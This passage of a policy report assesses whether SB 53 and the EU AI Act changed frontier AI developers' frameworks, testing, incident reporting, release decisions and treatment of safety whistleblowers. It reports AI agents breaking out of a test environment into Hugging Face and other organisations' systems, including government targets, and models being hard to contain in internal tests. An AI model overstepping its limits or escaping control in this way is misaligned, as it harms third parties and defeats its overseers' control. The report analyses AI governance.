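Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two frameworks, one for legal compliance and one they call their own approach. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in its compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its safety work, including practices that go beyond the law. Google has not published a separate compliance framework, and the GovAI commentary welcomes this because it considers the split unnecessary.

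OpenAI's separation of its legal framework from its Preparedness Framework could decide what California can enforce. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the Preparedness Framework over GPT-5.3-Codex. If the same thing happened today, OpenAI could answer that its legal framework is a different document. The Midas Project could reply that OpenAI says the two "together describe OpenAI's practices", and that the legal framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of governance. A court might accept either argument. A company that wanted to make its best promises in a form a regulator can't enforce would write its documents in much this way, but so might a company that simply wanted to promise more than the law requires.

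There is also some evidence that legal requirements lead a company to cover risks it might otherwise leave out. When Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. The compliance framework it had announced a few weeks earlier covers all of these, as does California's definition of catastrophic risk.

### What document scores can measure

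Independent groups have tried to score these frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These percentages don't measure legal compliance, since neither SB 53 nor the EU Code uses this list. A company could score 54% by matching the best developer on each criterion. The gap between this best-practice score and the median was widest in governance, where the two were 75% and 20%. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often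 because they relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them.

The study appeared in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before the 2026 revisions in the table above, so it is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of the laws' effects. Scoring the new versions on the same criteria would show whether the text had improved. Meta's score would probably rise because its document now names officers, and xAI's would probably fall because its document no longer has numerical limits. A scorer would also have to decide whether to combine Anthropic's two documents, or OpenAI's, before comparing them with Google's single document.

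The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with 33 indicators in six areas, according to Stelling and colleagues. A broader index can assess practices that a framework leaves out, but its overall grade is weaker evidence of whether a particular legal duty changed a particular document.

Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may not follow its written commitments, and that their scores measure whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. Scores based on public documents also leave out whatever a company sends only to regulators. OpenAI's public framework summarizes its EU framework, so the AI Office may have a more detailed version that would score higher.

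Another problem is that xAI's June 2026 framework repeats several passages, almost word for word, from the one OpenAI had published a month earlier. Both companies promise "internal governance structures and practices designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws". xAI may have copied OpenAI, or both may have used a common template. Both also say they "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but xAI's sections on those risks don't define any.

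## Whether testing, security and release decisions changed

The compute-triggered laws have had little visible effect on how developers test, secure and release their models. The clearest change is that OpenAI has started reporting some safety incidents to a regulator. Developers have restricted models and given outside evaluators access, but usually because of what a model could do or what had gone wrong in a test, rather than because of the laws.

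Most of this evidence comes from the companies or from anonymous employees, so it is weaker than the evidence about published documents. The same four checks still apply.

### Testing and outside evaluators

The leading developers were testing their models for dangerous abilities before any of the current laws took effect, so those laws don't explain the testing well. OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed to voluntary government testing a year before the EU's duties began. Executive Order 14110 may have encouraged them to sign those agreements, but the testing continued after Trump revoked the order.

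More testing does not always improve safety. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and California's SB 53 sets no standard for how secure a test environment must be.

The break-in did lead OpenAI to give outsiders access. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, got six days, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. Critics said METR needed more time and access. In September, Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices and assess its models.

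The break-in clearly explains OpenAI's invitation better than any law does. Anthropic's promise is harder to attribute. In late August, the AI Office had asked developers how much access they give to outside evaluators. Illinois had recently passed a law requiring annual audits, and Anthropic had just disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies' systems. Any of these could have prompted the promise. It will count as a change in conduct only once evaluators have done the work.

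### Security and models used inside the company

The best evidence that a developer gave up something for security comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the company had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security. It is unclear from the remark how long the delay lasted or whether the extra security was meant to stop thieves or to contain the model.

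Even a short delay of this kind could easily cost a company more than California's maximum penalty of $1 million. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, $1.80 per chip per hour, 100,000 H100 chips cost about $4.3 million a day, although the company can use them for something else while it waits. Fear of California's penalty is therefore an unlikely reason for Anthropic's decision. An EU fine could be large enough to matter, but Anthropic did not mention either law in the remarks that Mills reported.

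Outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office's August questions about model theft led anyone to improve their security, because neither side has published the answers.

SB 53 probably created one new practice for models used inside a company, because large developers now have to send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments. No earlier state law gave officials a right to these summaries.

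A company filing every three months would have had to submit two summaries by the time OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. If OpenAI submitted them, doing so did not lead it to fix the weaknesses in its test environment in time. The requirement may have prevented other failures that nobody heard about, but this one was close to the kind legislators had in mind when they required companies to consider internal use.

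There were many other failures. Nolan reports that by early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misaligned activity by its agents, and that in one case the agents had targeted the Australian government for the second time. The total is strong evidence that a company with a legal framework for SB 53 and the EU Code did not have its agents under control, though it does not show how serious each case was and may be high partly because OpenAI had started to look harder.

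### Reports to regulators

OpenAI's report to the AI Office about Hugging Face is the strongest evidence that the laws had an effect, because few developers regularly reported incidents before the laws.

The break-in also allows a comparison between two laws, because the company and the event were the same. The EU's law arguably required a report, and OpenAI filed one. California's Office of Emergency Services said the event fell below its threshold, and no report to the state is publicly known. This suggests that the legal duty led OpenAI to report, but the evidence isn't conclusive. California keeps such reports confidential, and OpenAI might have told European officials before announcing its role even if no law had required it. OpenAI also filed no formal report with the AI Office about RubyGems, so even in the EU its reporting was incomplete.

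The European Commission gives no example of a provider changing a safeguard because of talks with the AI Office. Uuk noted that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they changed after the incidents. Their answers could contain the first documented examples.

Even those examples might not show that a law caused the change. If OpenAI rebuilt its test environment in August, the break-in would be enough to explain it, and a letter from Brussels in October could not have caused it. A change that officials requested and the company had not planned would be much better evidence.

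### Decisions to delay, restrict or withhold a model

Developers made several decisions in 2026 that kept models from users or slowed their development:

| When | Decision | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic offers Claude Mythos only to selected companies | The model's hacking ability |
| June | Anthropic suspends Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | A US export-control directive |
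| After the July break-in | OpenAI deactivates the research model that led the attack | The break-in |
| Reported in November | Anthropic delays pre-training for a recent model | Security |
| Reported in November | OpenAI adopts safety requirements that could slow its releases | Unclear; probably its recent incidents and the growing power of its models |

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos is the most important of these as a safety decision, because the company gave up general sales of a very capable model. No compute-triggered law required this. SB 53 does not ban the release of a dangerous model, and the EU could not order a provider to reduce a risk until four months after the restriction. Britain has no compute-triggered law, yet its AI Security Institute could test Mythos while EU authorities could not. If Anthropic had restricted the model mainly to satisfy the AI Act, it would probably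 have given EU authorities access too.

SB 53 could have played a smaller part. Anthropic's legal framework for California covers cyberattacks, and the state can enforce it, so a careless release of Mythos might have violated it. Still, the danger of giving everyone a model that could exploit security flaws better than humans is enough to explain the decision.

Export control law clearly caused the June suspension, but it did not depend on training compute. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois give officials no comparable power. The European Commission has such a power but does not appear to have used it.

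There is little evidence that the AI Act's duties have delayed or limited model releases in Europe. The best-known delay in access, the EU cybersecurity agency's wait for Mythos 5, resulted from Anthropic's own restrictions and the American directive. If a developer withholds a model from Europe, the reason may be hard to identify, because privacy, copyright and competition law also apply there.

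By November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release their strongest models at all. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates and reported that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, but there were enough of them that the account probably reflects more than the views of a few unhappy employees.

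OpenAI responded that it had adopted the new safety requirements. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". These statements suggest that safety concerns could affect future releases, although neither company is reported to have given a legal reason.

Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The most serious incidents of 2026 involved models in testing, including one that OpenAI never meant to release. California law also doesn't require developers to publish reports on models they withhold, so outsiders get the least information about the models that most worry their developers.

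### Investors, customers and insurers

Commercial pressure could also affect these decisions, though not always in favour of caution. Employees at several AI companies told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. But PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argued in September for slowing down. He said that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment, meaning how reliably models pursue the aims their developers intend. According to Mills, Amodei made a similar argument when Anthropic went public.

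These statements are evidence of what Amodei wants, but not evidence that Anthropic has slowed down by a year or two. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, Burke of the Associated Press asked what the two companies stood to gain from their warnings while they were also trying to shape how governments control AI. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company can benefit from rules it helped write. But the warnings could also be sincere, and many of the companies' employees evidently share the concerns behind them.

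There is no good public evidence that a customer or insurer made a leading developer delay a model. Such pressure may still have existed, since it would usually appear in private contracts.

### Employees who raised concerns

SB 53 requires an anonymous reporting channel, but OpenAI had already created a hotline for staff concerns by mid-2024, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The law also added some protection against retaliation.

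Three cases show how little that protection covers. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups and published the letter on 8 October.

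ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

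It is unclear from the public facts who is right. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to protect such details, which could help an attacker, but anyone investigating how agents escaped from OpenAI's systems would need to know how those systems worked. OpenAI has not said exactly what the three shared or which policy they broke.

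None of the three appears to have brought a claim under a whistleblower law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Nolan, said that California protects people who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to a private safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one. As safety researchers, the three might have counted as "covered employees" under SB 53, but the law does not list METR among the recipients of protected reports.

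Bullock's caution makes sense as a general rule, because companies would be reluctant to admit evaluators if any employee could legally give them anything. A narrower protection still seems worth having. It could cover honest answers to an evaluator the company hired, on the subject the evaluator was hired to investigate. Without that, employees have to guess which answers might get them fired, and the evaluator learns less. The researchers said they feared that the company's handling of their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

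Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 after three years of pre-training work there and at OpenAI. Coxon had gone public with concerns about AI escaping human control, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that the resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to support the same legislation. The case showed that an employee could get lawmakers' attention by publishing a letter, without using any of the channels in SB 53. Because Coxon resigned, it did not test the law against retaliation.

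The third case is in court, which has yet to rule. A former xAI engineer claims that the company fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. SB 53's special protection concerns catastrophic risk, so it would be a poor fit for a complaint about bias. Older California employment law might help him more.

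Other employees may have used the official channels successfully without the public knowing, so these cases may be a poor sample.

### Whether the laws made a difference

Critics can make a good case that the laws changed little. Developers had safety tests and OpenAI had a staff hotline before the laws applied, and the worst incidents happened at companies that had written frameworks to comply with them. According to the state, California's law, SB 53, did not even require a report on the Hugging Face break-in. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have accepted his original, stronger proposal, SB 1047, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 1047 might not have prevented the break-in either, but an outside auditor could have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment.

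OpenAI's position also supports the critics. The company had opposed SB 53, but after its models hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI also wants the state laws to become the basis for a national standard, so it has an interest in making them look adequate. Even so, a company rarely asks for stricter rules if the existing ones have already forced it to make large changes.

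The little that is known about costs also suggests that the laws had a small effect. No developer appears to have published what it spends on complying with SB 53 or the EU's model rules. The closest official figure is BIS's estimate of about 333 hours a year per company for its abandoned reporting rule. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is about $67,000, or 0.1% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for the computing in a training run of 10^26 operations. The European duties must cost more, because they include risk assessment and mitigation. But companies that opposed these laws had good reason to publicise any large compliance costs.

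A more favourable view is that the laws stopped developers from abandoning practices they had adopted voluntarily. On this view, competition was pushing developers to do less, so the absence of dramatic change would be a success. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the main amendments to SB 53 and presented them as a first-in-the-nation transparency requirement for the largest AI companies.

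If that is right, practices required by law should have lasted better than practices left to the company. The documents show roughly this pattern. Anthropic's legal framework still covers cyberattacks and nuclear risks that its voluntary policy dropped. No law required Anthropic's promise to pause or xAI's numerical limits, and both have gone. The pattern is much harder to find in what companies do. No leading developer is known to have stopped testing for dangerous abilities, but the companies have strong reasons of their own to continue, including the fear of releasing a model that causes a disaster. The laws probably protect the practice of publishing, but there is much less reason to think they protect the quality of the tests or the strength of the safeguards.

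A third argument is that the laws are still building governments' capacity to supervise AI, and most of the benefit will come later. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that officials can't keep up with AI development unaided, because often only the people who helped create a model can identify its risks. If so, rights to demand information and protection for employees who volunteer it would be valuable even before a regulator punishes anyone.

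There are signs of change in Europe. Larger providers were still hesitant to share information in March 2026, as Bertuzzi reported, but by early December OpenAI and Anthropic had both answered the European Commission's questions about their incidents. The incidents increased the pressure to answer, but the Commission's new power to fine companies very likely helped too.

Supporters of the capacity argument can use it to excuse almost any lack of results. It is most convincing for the AI Office, which has acquired powers, staff and outside experts, and much less so for California, whose emergency agency still can't routinely inspect a developer. Even in the EU, officials mostly rely on what companies choose to describe. Better supervision would also not be enough on its own because, according to Mills, researchers have not yet found a technical way to control the most advanced models. Regulators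 therefore can't require companies to build in such a control, though they can order them to keep a model off the market or stop using it.
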